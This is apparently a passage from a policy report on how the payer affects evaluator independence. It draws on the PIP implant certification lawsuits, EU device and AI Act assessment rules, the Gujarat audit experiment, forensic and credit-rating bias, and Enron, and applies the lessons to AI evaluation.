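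### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants worldwide. It hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company, as its notified body. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also examined the design file and certified the design in March 2004 and again in May 2009. The file specified a medical-grade gel from an American supplier, NuSil.

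A criminal investigation later established that PIP had been using an unapproved gel, a much cheaper industrial silicone, since October 2002, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. PIP used the unapproved gel at random, so some implants contained the right gel and others did not. It deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records, and its employees hid the gel when they learned that auditors were coming.

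Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV visited PIP's factory eight times and announced every visit in advance. PIP passed each time, although TÜV never physically inspected an implant.

The French health products agency learned of possible problems in 2009. Its inspectors found the wrong gel at the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. By then hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants. Health authorities in France and several other countries advised women to have them removed as a precaution, because the implants could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation. A woman could find out which gel she had only by having surgery. A French court convicted PIP's managers of aggravated deception and fraud in 2016.

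Accounts differ on how easily TÜV could have caught the fraud. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that TÜV never audited PIP's business records, and that PIP falsified invoices to make its purchases of medical gel look normal. The French appeal court whose judgment went to the Cour de cassation relied on the criminal investigation and found that the auditors had checked the purchasing department on visits between 2004 and 2009, and that PIP had not falsified its records of NuSil gel. Those records showed that PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of the implants.

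TÜV replied that the comparison was harder than it sounded, because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel from a long list of raw materials, work out how much each type of implant needed, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. TÜV saw no reason to do this without a sign of trouble, and said PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other manufacturers' until 2007. These are fair points about a routine audit, but PIP's output in 2004 equaled that of the previous three years combined, and its purchases had been falling sharply since 2002, so leftover stock was an unlikely explanation. The judges added that TÜV could simply have asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered.

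The courts found negligence, and nothing in their findings suggests that TÜV passed PIP to keep its fee. A publicly funded inspector might also have missed the fraud if it had announced every visit and tested no implants. One German court noted that PIP had deceived the French authorities too. Payment by the manufacturer may still have given TÜV little reason to do more than the rules required, as in the example of the €30,000 certifier. The facts of the case are consistent with that explanation but don't confirm it.

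### Could the patients hold the certifier responsible?

PIP was bankrupt, so many of the women sued TÜV, whose work they had relied on without having a contract with it. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, claimed €40,000 and argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what a notified body's duties were.

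The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies work to protect the people who use the devices, but it left each country's law to determine whether those people could claim damages.

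A notified body therefore had to act on evidence of a problem but had no general duty to look for it. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen doubt that a certifier could discover a fraud like PIP's through announced visits alone, and add that certification depends on companies being willing to follow the rules. In June 2017 the German court rejected Schmitt's claim, finding that she had not shown that TÜV knew or should have known about the fraud before her operation.

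French courts took a decade to reach the opposite result. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned the reversal in 2018. In a second group of cases, the Aix court changed its position. The court explained in *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) that TÜV should have noticed the mismatch between gel and implants and responded with surprise visits, which would have exposed the fraud. It accepted 13,456 claims and confirmed a provisional payment of €3,000 for each woman's anxiety, or about €40 million in all. It rejected another 6,205 claims because the documents did not show that the women had the model TÜV had certified.

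The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also found two TÜV companies liable, the notified body and the French affiliate that carried out checks for it. It awarded provisional sums of €3,000 to €6,000. But it limited the companies' liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010, as reported in Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP : le certificateur TÜV à nouveau condamné*.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the Aix court's finding that both companies had failed in their duties. It sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon because the Aix judges had held TÜV liable for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began and more than three years before the audit that should have caught it. Two further rulings in 2024 confirmed that a certifier can be liable for failing to make inspections that could have revealed the defect, according to *Product Liability and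 Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025). The Aix court has also set the first final payments, for a representative group of 13 women, Monitoreamos reported in *Tribunal francés ordenó indemnización a favor de víctimas de prótesis mamarias*.

Damages on this scale should make careless certification less attractive because they increase the evaluator's loss, in the earlier renewal inequality, if someone exposes a bad report. But France's highest court confirmed TÜV's breach of duty 13 years after the fraud came to light and almost 19 years after the audit in question. A manager planning audits in 2004 would probably have given little weight to a judgment so far in the future. A German patient with the same implants would also have received nothing from TÜV.

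### Stricter rules and a shortage of certifiers

Governments began reforming the system before the court cases had ended. The European Commission proposed a new regulation on medical devices in 2012. Because the regulation would take years to pass, officials planned to start surprise inspections by notified bodies in early 2013, according to Citeline's *Surprise Inspections, And More, Coming Soon To The EU*.

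Surprise visits addressed the weakness PIP had exploited, because its staff hid the gel only when they expected visitors. Suppose a factory has a one-in-five chance of a surprise visit each year. Over seven years, about as long as PIP's fraud lasted, the chance of at least one visit is 79%. Over the first two years it is only 36%, so many patients could still receive bad implants before anyone found out.

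The final regulation, approved in 2017, kept the manufacturer as the paying client and tried to control the certifier in other ways. Notified bodies had to make unannounced audits and rotate the assessors they sent to each manufacturer, as many countries require of company auditors. Experts from outside the country joined the national authority in deciding whether a body was fit to certify devices. The authorities had to fully reassess each body after three years. Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time* reports that the Commission later proposed lengthening this interval to five years to free up the bodies' time.

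The regulation took effect in May 2021, and a parallel one for diagnostic tests followed a year later. Both applied to devices already on sale as well as new ones. The European Commission says the much stricter requirements, the notified bodies' limited capacity and manufacturers' lack of preparation together created a risk that important devices would disappear from the market. The EU therefore gave older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on their risk class. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*, the EU extended the transition periods several times because of the bottleneck at the notified bodies.

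Part of the shortage would have appeared even if stricter control had driven no certifiers away. Suppose certifiers can handle 4,000 certificates a year and a new law requires manufacturers to replace 20,000 old ones. The work takes five years, or ten if each assessment now takes twice as long. If it takes ten and certificates expire after five, the first replacements are due for renewal before certifiers finish the backlog. The Commission attributes the shortage to both this surge in demand and the stricter rules, so we can't tell from the European experience how much of the shortage came from supervising certifiers more closely.

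The delays also created safety risks, because patients waited for new devices while older ones could stay on sale under certificates issued under the previous rules. But a shortage of certifiers may have made each one more independent, because a dissatisfied manufacturer may have been unable to switch to another.

### The proposal to loosen the rules

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) on medical devices and diagnostic tests. According to *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), an official evaluation had concluded that the existing rules caused unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays for patients.

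The proposal would reduce how often notified bodies check manufacturers. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025), more audits would be remote, there would be fewer routine follow-up audits, and unannounced audits would happen only "for-cause". Certificates now last at most five years, but under the proposal they would generally have no expiry date, according to the UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*. Notified bodies would still carry out periodic reviews based on risk. In the example of the 20,000 certificates, removing the expiry date would eliminate the second wave of work, which is a strong argument for it.

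The limit on surprise audits is harder to justify after PIP. It largely restores the position the EU court described in 2017, under which a notified body had to investigate only after finding a reason for suspicion. The body would usually decide for itself whether it had found one, and its client would prefer that it hadn't. The French judges thought PIP's purchasing records gave TÜV ample cause for a surprise visit, but TÜV didn't treat them that way at the time. Random visits don't depend on this judgment, but they take up assessors' time, mostly at honest factories. The EU could reasonably make them rarer or aim them at the riskiest devices while keeping them partly random.

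Manufacturers would also discuss their applications with notified bodies in a structured way. Companies have complained that certifiers can't advise them, and earlier answers could prevent wasted applications. But an assessor who has told a company how to meet a requirement may later find it awkward to say that the company has failed. The national authority that oversees notified bodies would act as a kind of ombudsperson in disputes between them and manufacturers.

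The proposal would also cut fees by at least 50% for the smallest companies and at least 25% for other small companies, according to Technology Industries of Finland's *Extensive Proposal to Amend Medical Device Regulations*. The trade association warns that these discounts could push certification into a few large organizations, because most of the notified bodies' clients are small or medium-sized. Manufacturers would then have less opportunity to shop around, but the queues could also grow longer again.

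The notified bodies oppose the plan. In July 2026 they sent an open letter to members of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. In TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, the head of the German association of TÜV inspection companies warned that many defects would come to light only after someone became suspicious or was hurt. The association has a financial interest, since fewer audits mean less income, and it says in its statement that the bodies' economic basis is at risk. Support for such visits is surprising from this industry, because TÜV Rheinland spent years arguing in court that it had no duty to make them without evidence of a problem. A legal requirement protects the public and the certifiers' revenue, because no certifier loses business to a competitor that skips the visits.

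### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act adopted the notified-body system for some of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, but for most of them it lets the developer check its own system and declare that it complies. Apart from AI in regulated products, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently need a notified body, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). This law, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its high-risk rules.

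| High-risk AI system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring, education and welfare benefits | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system for a private buyer | The developer, if it has fully applied recognized standards; otherwise a notified body of its choice | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions | The developer, on the same condition; otherwise a public authority | 2 December 2027 |
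| AI safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

A welfare ministry that wants AI to pick out claims for investigation therefore doesn't need an independent evaluation under the Act. The seller assesses the system if the ministry buys it, and the ministry does so if it writes the software itself. A public body must generally also do its own assessment of how a high-risk system will affect people's fundamental rights. An outside evaluator would be involved only if the ministry decided to hire one, and hiring the evaluator would give the ministry influence over it.

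Adding AI to a product doesn't create a need for an outside assessor either. If product law lets a manufacturer that follows recognized standards assess its own product, the manufacturer can still do so when the product contains high-risk AI, as long as it also follows standards that cover the AI requirements. The Commission's proposal on medical devices would also take them out of the Act's high-risk category, Medical Device Network reported. Medical AI would then come under the device rules that the same proposal loosens.

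Article 31 of the Act requires a notified body to be independent of the developer, the developer's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors must not help to design, sell or use the systems it assesses, and it must not do consulting work that could compromise its judgment. These rules restrict the side business that worried critics of the accounting firms, but they still let the developer choose the notified body, pay it and switch to another next time.

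The AI Act is also short of assessors, even before its rules take effect. The European Commission cited delays in designating assessment bodies, along with missing standards and guidance, as reasons for postponing the rules. To fill the gap, the Omnibus lets bodies that already certify products assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. Authorities must already have checked that these bodies meet certain requirements, including the main ones on independence, and the bodies must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. That deadline is six months before the rules for products begin, so the temporary arrangement will mostly help companies that want an early assessment.

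### When the state certifies its own tools

Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the public authority that supervises a biometric system on the market also assesses it if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use it, so the developer does not choose the notified body. In each country this is the data protection authority or another body with the same legal guarantees of independence. For systems used by EU institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

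A company that develops face recognition software for a police force can't look for a more lenient certifier, and the police force can't replace the data protection authority that assesses the software. The authority loses no future contract if it refuses certification. Of the arrangements in European product law, this one goes furthest toward removing the commercial conflict of interest.

The arrangement still leaves some conflicts within the state. The government that wants the police to have the software usually also proposes the authority's budget. A refusal could embarrass a minister who has promised results, as a candid report on Robodebt would have done. Legal guarantees of independence make direct orders unlikely, but they don't ensure that the authority has enough money or engineers. The authority also has to supervise the system after approving it, so if it later finds a serious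 fault, it may have to admit that its own assessment missed something. A separate supervisor would not have to make that admission.

The developer can also avoid the public assessment by assessing the system itself, even when the customer is a police force, if recognized standards exist and it has applied them in full. So if the shortage of standards that helped to delay the Act continued, there would be more outside assessment. Once the standards are ready, the public authority may have few systems to assess.

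The Commission's AI Office supervises many AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. Under the Omnibus, the Commission is now responsible for any outside assessment these systems need before sale. A large AI company therefore can't choose a friendly private certifier for a biometric product based on its own model. But the Commission also wants European companies to adopt AI quickly. The Omnibus calls for the AI Office to have enough money and permanent expert staff. Stein and colleagues estimated, as a rough first approximation, that a jurisdiction as large as the EU might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. If the AI Office doesn't get enough staff, developers will face the same queues as medical device makers, and governments will probably face the same pressure to relax the rules.

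## Does changing who pays change what evaluators report?

The European reforms can't show what a different payer would have achieved, because manufacturers still chose and paid their certifiers. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide a better test. Researchers and the state regulator randomly picked about half of a group of factories and changed how their audits were paid for.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

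Since 1996, Gujarat's heavily polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke. The rules already barred auditors from working for the same factory more than three years in a row and let the regulator strike off those who filed false reports. Even so, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the factories all said the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about $800, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

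The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. The old system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
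- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter earned $700 per audit and the most accurate half earned $1,050.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants under the old system. The auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. A reading in that range meets the legal limit without being low enough to raise suspicion.

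Under the old system, 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed that the plant complied. The reforms reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued. At the reformed plants, 39% of the soot and dust readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned it to the plant than when the plant had hired it. This makes it unlikely that the better-paid work simply attracted more honest auditors. It is also unlikely that firms reported honestly just because they had more money, since each firm had the same funds whichever kind of plant it was auditing.

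The factories responded to the more truthful reports by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the readings from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system are capped. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is because honest audits changed behavior mainly where factories expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator often imposed its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings more than ten times the limit, but rarely for small violations.

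### How much of the effect came from the payer?

The experiment can't show whether changing who pays would, on its own, change what evaluators report, because every reformed plant got all four changes. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and the 80% figure comes from the second year, when all four were in force.

The renewal inequality from earlier helps explain what each part may have done. Under the old system, an auditor could gain future work by pleasing the plant. Random assignment and pooled payment removed most of that gain because the plant no longer decided whether to rehire the auditor. Back-checks made false reports more likely to be caught, and the higher fee and accuracy bonus gave auditors more to lose if they were.

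Duflo and colleagues argue that each of these parts depended on the others. If a pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep picking lenient ones. If auditors faced back-checks but plants still hired them, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. And without back-checks, auditors could simply pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring and rewards mattered in their own right. Auditors reported more pollution at the reformed plants from the start of the first year, before the bonus existed. Their reported readings then rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. Audit firms that had recently faced a back-check at a plant under the old system also became more accurate at other such plants. But this evidence rests on timing, not random assignment, and something else might have changed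 at the same moments.

The results are stronger evidence for replacing the whole arrangement than for replacing the payer alone. They come from a market in which many auditors seem to have invented data. The same reforms would probably have a smaller effect in a field where most evaluators do the tests they are paid for, because there is less false reporting to remove. Two years may also be too short to reveal new forms of corruption, such as back-checkers colluding with auditors.

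### Forensic experts and the side that hired them

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess sex offenders from their case files. Courts use such assessments to help decide whether to keep an offender in custody after a prison sentence ends. The experiment changed only the client and involved no faked measurements.

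According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts received free training on two standard risk scales. Three weeks later they returned to score files, at $100 per file, for what they believed was a real legal case. A retired lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes and told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defense. All the experts then scored the same three main files. Only four guessed that the case was a deception.

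One of the scales was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which offenders who score 30 or more are usually considered dangerous. On all three files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defense. In 29% of all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher than the defense's expert did. Ordinary disagreement should produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3% of the time.

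*Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) reports that the largest difference between prosecution and defense experts' scores was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the experts were unbiased. That is a sizable bias, but many experts on opposite sides would still agree.

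Scores on the other scale, the Static-99R, differed less between the two sides, and the gap was statistically significant in only one of four cases, according to a summary posted by the campaign group RSOL Wisconsin, *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013). This is probably because the PCL-R requires more personal judgment. Its scorers must decide, for example, whether an offender is "glib" or superficially charming, and two honest people can read the same file differently. The Static-99R has more structured rules, which leave less room for sympathy with the client.

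But evaluators still have to explain a structured score to a court. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarizes a study of how experts do this. Those who usually worked for the defense preferred to compare an offender with a routine group and report the chance of reoffending within five years, while those who usually worked for the prosecution preferred a high-risk comparison group and a ten-year period. Two experts could therefore give a judge very different impressions of the same score. The study was not an experiment, so it can't show whether clients caused these habits or chose experts who already had them.

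The 2013 experiment largely avoided that problem because it assigned experts to sides at random. In real trials, selection adds to the bias. Neal surveyed 206 forensic psychologists who practiced where the death penalty was in force. Eighteen would take death penalty cases from the defense, or from the defense and the court, but not from the prosecution. None would work for the prosecution but refuse the defense. The eighteen opposed the death penalty more strongly than colleagues who would work for anyone.

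Both groups in the experiment earned the same fee, so the bias didn't come from one side paying more. It may have come from gratitude, a feeling of being on a team, the lawyer's account of the case, or his hints about future work. The experiment can't separate these influences. When the researchers later showed the experts their scores, most thought the bias affected other people. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. This fits Moore and colleagues' theory that professionals drift toward a client's view without noticing.

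Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany judged whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was credible. Each was told to imagine being hired by the defense, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. Those working for the victim's lawyer rated the allegation's credibility at an average of about 27 out of 100, compared with about 20 for those working for the defense. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the defense's experts put significantly more emphasis on evidence against the allegation. Using a structured method for weighing competing explanations made no clear difference to either result.

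The German study was a weaker test of payment than the American one, because participants knew it was a study and received only a small voucher or course credit. It also had fewer participants than planned. But Otzipka and Volbert describe another pair of studies that used the same letters from supposed clients, and only one of them produced a bias. They also cite research that found the bias mainly in ambiguous cases. Clients probably do affect expert judgment, but the effect in the American experiment may be nearer the upper end of the usual range.

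### What happened when a rating agency changed its payer

Credit ratings provide a natural experiment. S&P began charging bond issuers in 1974, when Moody's already did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch. Moody's ratings served as a benchmark, since anything that made both agencies equally more generous would not have changed the gap between them.

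When investors paid S&P, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After issuers started paying, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The ratings rose only for bonds that promised larger fees, which gave S&P more reason to please the issuer, or had lower credit quality, which gave the issuer more to gain from leniency. A general change in S&P's methods would be less likely to produce that pattern.

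This study comes closest to isolating a change of payer, although S&P may have made other changes around the same time. A higher rating also isn't necessarily less accurate. S&P might have been too strict when investors paid, since bond buyers may prefer cautious ratings.

*Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...* (Xia, 2014) compares S&P's ratings of each company before and after the company was also rated by Egan-Jones, which, unlike S&P, was paid by investors. S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in the company's credit risk after Egan-Jones began rating it, although S&P's own payer stayed the same. According to the digest of the paper in CFA Institute's *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality...* (2014), markets also reacted more to S&P's ratings, which suggests that investors found them more informative.

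This seems to contradict Becker and Milbourn's finding that competition lowered the quality of ratings. The difference may be that issuers could not hire Egan-Jones or stop its coverage by declining to pay. Egan-Jones gave investors a second opinion that could make a lenient S&P rating look odd. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when. If it chose companies that investors were already worried about, S&P might have examined them more closely anyway.

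Investor payment doesn't reliably produce better ratings. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared investor-paid Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither payment model was consistently stricter or more accurate. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. The agencies also differ in staff and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of payment, but it does show that other differences can outweigh that effect.

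Investors can also bias the raters they pay. Columbia Law School's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned toward the interests of the investor who was their client. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might notice it. The American insurers that buy lenient private ratings have similar interests, and their ratings don't get the same scrutiny.

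### Company money in medical research

Medicine has many more studies to compare, but nobody assigned their sponsors at random. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by the medical evidence organization Cochrane, combined 75 papers that each compared drug or device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors.

Manufacturer-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If half of independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 64% of manufacturer-funded ones would. The data on harmful side effects were too sparse to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

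Poor technique doesn't seem to explain the gap. Company-funded studies did about as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. A company can still get a favorable result from a well-run study by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or measuring an outcome on which the drug does well. The conclusions of company-funded studies also matched their results less often, a weakness similar to that of the missile software reviewers' generous summary.

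Companies may pay for large studies mainly when earlier evidence suggests that a product will work, while public funders take on less promising questions. That would explain part of the difference without any bias in the studies. Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions, so the figures are better read as a persistent pattern than as a measure of funding's effect.

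| Setting | What varied | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits in Gujarat | Who chose and paid the auditor, plus the fee, back-checks and later a bonus | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance | The parts can't be separated, and the old system was unusually corrupt |
| Forensic risk scores | Which side experts believed had hired them | Up to 0.85 standard deviations on the more subjective scale, less on the structured one | Payment is mixed with loyalty and the lawyer's briefing, and later studies disagree |
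| S&P's switch to issuer payment | Who paid S&P | Ratings rose to match Moody's, mainly on bonds with stronger conflicts | One agency, and higher ratings may not be less accurate |
| Arrival of Egan-Jones | Whether an investor-paid agency also rated the company | S&P's ratings responded more to risk | Egan-Jones chose which companies to rate |
| Drug and device studies | Whether the manufacturer sponsored the study | Favorable results 1.27 times as likely | No random assignment, and companies may back better products |

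### What this predicts for AI tests

Some AI tests have fixed scoring, such as when software marks a model's answers to 1,000 questions against a list of correct ones. The forensic experiment suggests that clients will have little influence on how honest evaluators score these tests. However, Gujarat's auditors reported false pollution readings, even though those are also numbers compared with a fixed limit. Fixed scoring reduces unconscious bias, but deterring evaluators from making up results requires a real chance that someone will repeat the test.

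The client may have more influence over what evaluators compare a score with, and how they describe it, than over the score itself. The comparison groups in the Static-99R study and the weak alternatives in drug trials are examples. Suppose a benefits system wrongly flags 4% of honest claimants. One evaluator writes that it makes a third fewer mistakes than the old system, which flagged 6%. Another writes that it will wrongly accuse 40,000 people for every million honest claimants. Both statements are correct, but a ministry that wants to launch the system will prefer the first.

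Open-ended judgments should be easier to bias. Deciding whether a model tried to deceive users in its conversations, or whether a company's precautions against misuse are good enough, is like deciding whether an offender is glib. A modest bias would change the verdict only in close cases. Three extra points on the PCL-R would move an offender from 28 to 31, past the usual danger mark of 30, but would leave one who scored 15 well below it. The payer should therefore matter most for AI systems about which reasonable evaluators disagree, and least for those that are obviously safe or obviously dangerous.

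It is hard to guess from these studies how large the effect is on AI evaluators. It could be smaller, because courtroom experts work in an adversarial system, while an AI evaluator's client may sincerely ask for the truth. It could also be larger, because the forensic experts spent only 15 minutes with a lawyer, while an AI evaluator may spend months with a client's staff and hope for another contract. The prosecution in that experiment also fairly closely resembles a ministry that has committed itself to an AI system, since both are public bodies that have already taken a position.

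The forensic design would suit AI evaluation well. Researchers could give evaluators identical test results and conversations, and tell them at random that the developer, a government agency or an independent fund had hired them. Separately varying the chance of future work would show whether evaluators are influenced by the client's wishes or by the hope of another contract, which neither the Gujarat experiment nor the forensic one could establish. The evaluators would have to believe that the job was real, and in a field this small the deception might work only once. After the forensic experiment, one of the researchers, Marcus Boccaccini, told Pacific Standard that the team was "pretty sure" the participants would never believe them again.

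## Which safeguards work while the client still pays?

The Gujarat reforms took the choice of auditor away from the factories. Most governments instead let the client choose and pay the evaluator, and add rules to protect the evaluator's judgment, as they do for company audits. The main American rules date from the collapse of the energy company Enron, which also destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

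### What Enron's auditors knew

Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Andersen had charged millions of dollars to help design the deals that kept losses and debts out of Enron's accounts, so its auditors were checking their own firm's work.

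Andersen's auditors knew that Enron's accounting was risky. In February 1999 the lead auditor noted that many of Enron's practices "push limits," and Andersen put Enron in its "Maximum" risk category that year and the next. On 5 February 2001, 14 senior partners met to decide whether to keep the client. They discussed the fund that Enron's finance chief ran, which did business with Enron, but concluded that they had the people and procedures to manage the risk. Fox News (2015) reported that they also estimated Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. The next month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron work.

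Andersen gave some warning to Enron's audit committee, the directors who dealt with the auditor. Its charts rated several accounting practices as high risk, but it didn't recommend changing them. The committee's chairman recalled that the auditors usually sounded comfortable. When a senator asked him whether any auditor had ever admitted to being too close to management, he answered, "They would not last very long if they did that." Investors saw only the published accounts, which Andersen had approved.

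In October 2001 Enron cut its reported equity by $1.2 billion because Andersen had decided that a method Andersen itself had recommended broke accounting rules. Democracy Now!'s *Money and Connections Bought Enron Power* reports that Andersen later admitted ordering the destruction of thousands of documents after learning of a government inquiry. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it gave up its licenses. The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* recounts that the Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but too late to save the firm.

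The partners' meeting looks more like deliberate calculation than the unconscious drift that Moore and colleagues described, though the record doesn't prove that the fees determined their decision. The partners may have sincerely believed that careful work would keep them out of trouble.

Under the U.S. Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in July 2002, companies still pay their auditors, but the audit committee hires them rather than management. The act also restricted the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit, limited how long a partner can stay with a client, and created a public inspector, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

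### Rules that make a client less valuable

Several of the act's rules work by reducing V, the value of future work in the renewal inequality.

The act bars auditors from selling certain other services, including bookkeeping and internal auditing, to companies they audit. The audit committee must approve any permitted extra service in advance. In the earlier example, future work worth $6 million made the gain from shading $1.8 million, against an expected loss of $1 million. If half of that work was consulting, a ban on consulting would cut the gain to $0.9 million, which is less than the expected loss.

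Moore and colleagues reviewed studies of whether consulting fees had biased audits and found mixed results, so the benefit of the ban is uncertain. The ban also leaves the audit fee in place, which for Enron was about $25 million a year. A ban should help more where evaluation is a sideline, as when a company that sells training data to AI developers also ranks their models.

Rotation requires the lead partner and the reviewing partner to leave a company's audit after five years, according to SailPoint's summary of the act. A new partner has no past leniency to defend, which should interrupt the slide that Moore and colleagues described. But the audit firm can stay, so the new partner still works for a firm that wants to keep the client. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) studied a large group of US companies and found no evidence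 that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved them.

Making the whole firm leave would reduce V more, at least near the end of its term. Gujarat already had such a rule, but false reports were still common. Factories still chose their next auditor, so a lenient firm could expect other factories to hire it.

Cooling-off periods address the risk that an auditor will favor a client in the hope of getting a job there. Under the act, a firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm during the previous year. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found that companies with a former partner of their auditor among their officers or directors made larger accounting adjustments of the kind managers can use to improve reported profits. That supports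 the concern, but such companies may differ in other ways, and the study didn't test whether a year's wait is long enough. The rule also covers only a few senior jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and their auditors.

### Public inspection

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years otherwise. Its inspectors choose which audits to review mostly by risk and sometimes at random, check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion, and publish the results for each firm. An auditor who gives in to a client therefore knows that an inspector the client didn't hire may review the audit. Audit firms don't pay for the inspections directly. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, which Thomson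 Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) put at $306 million for 2026.

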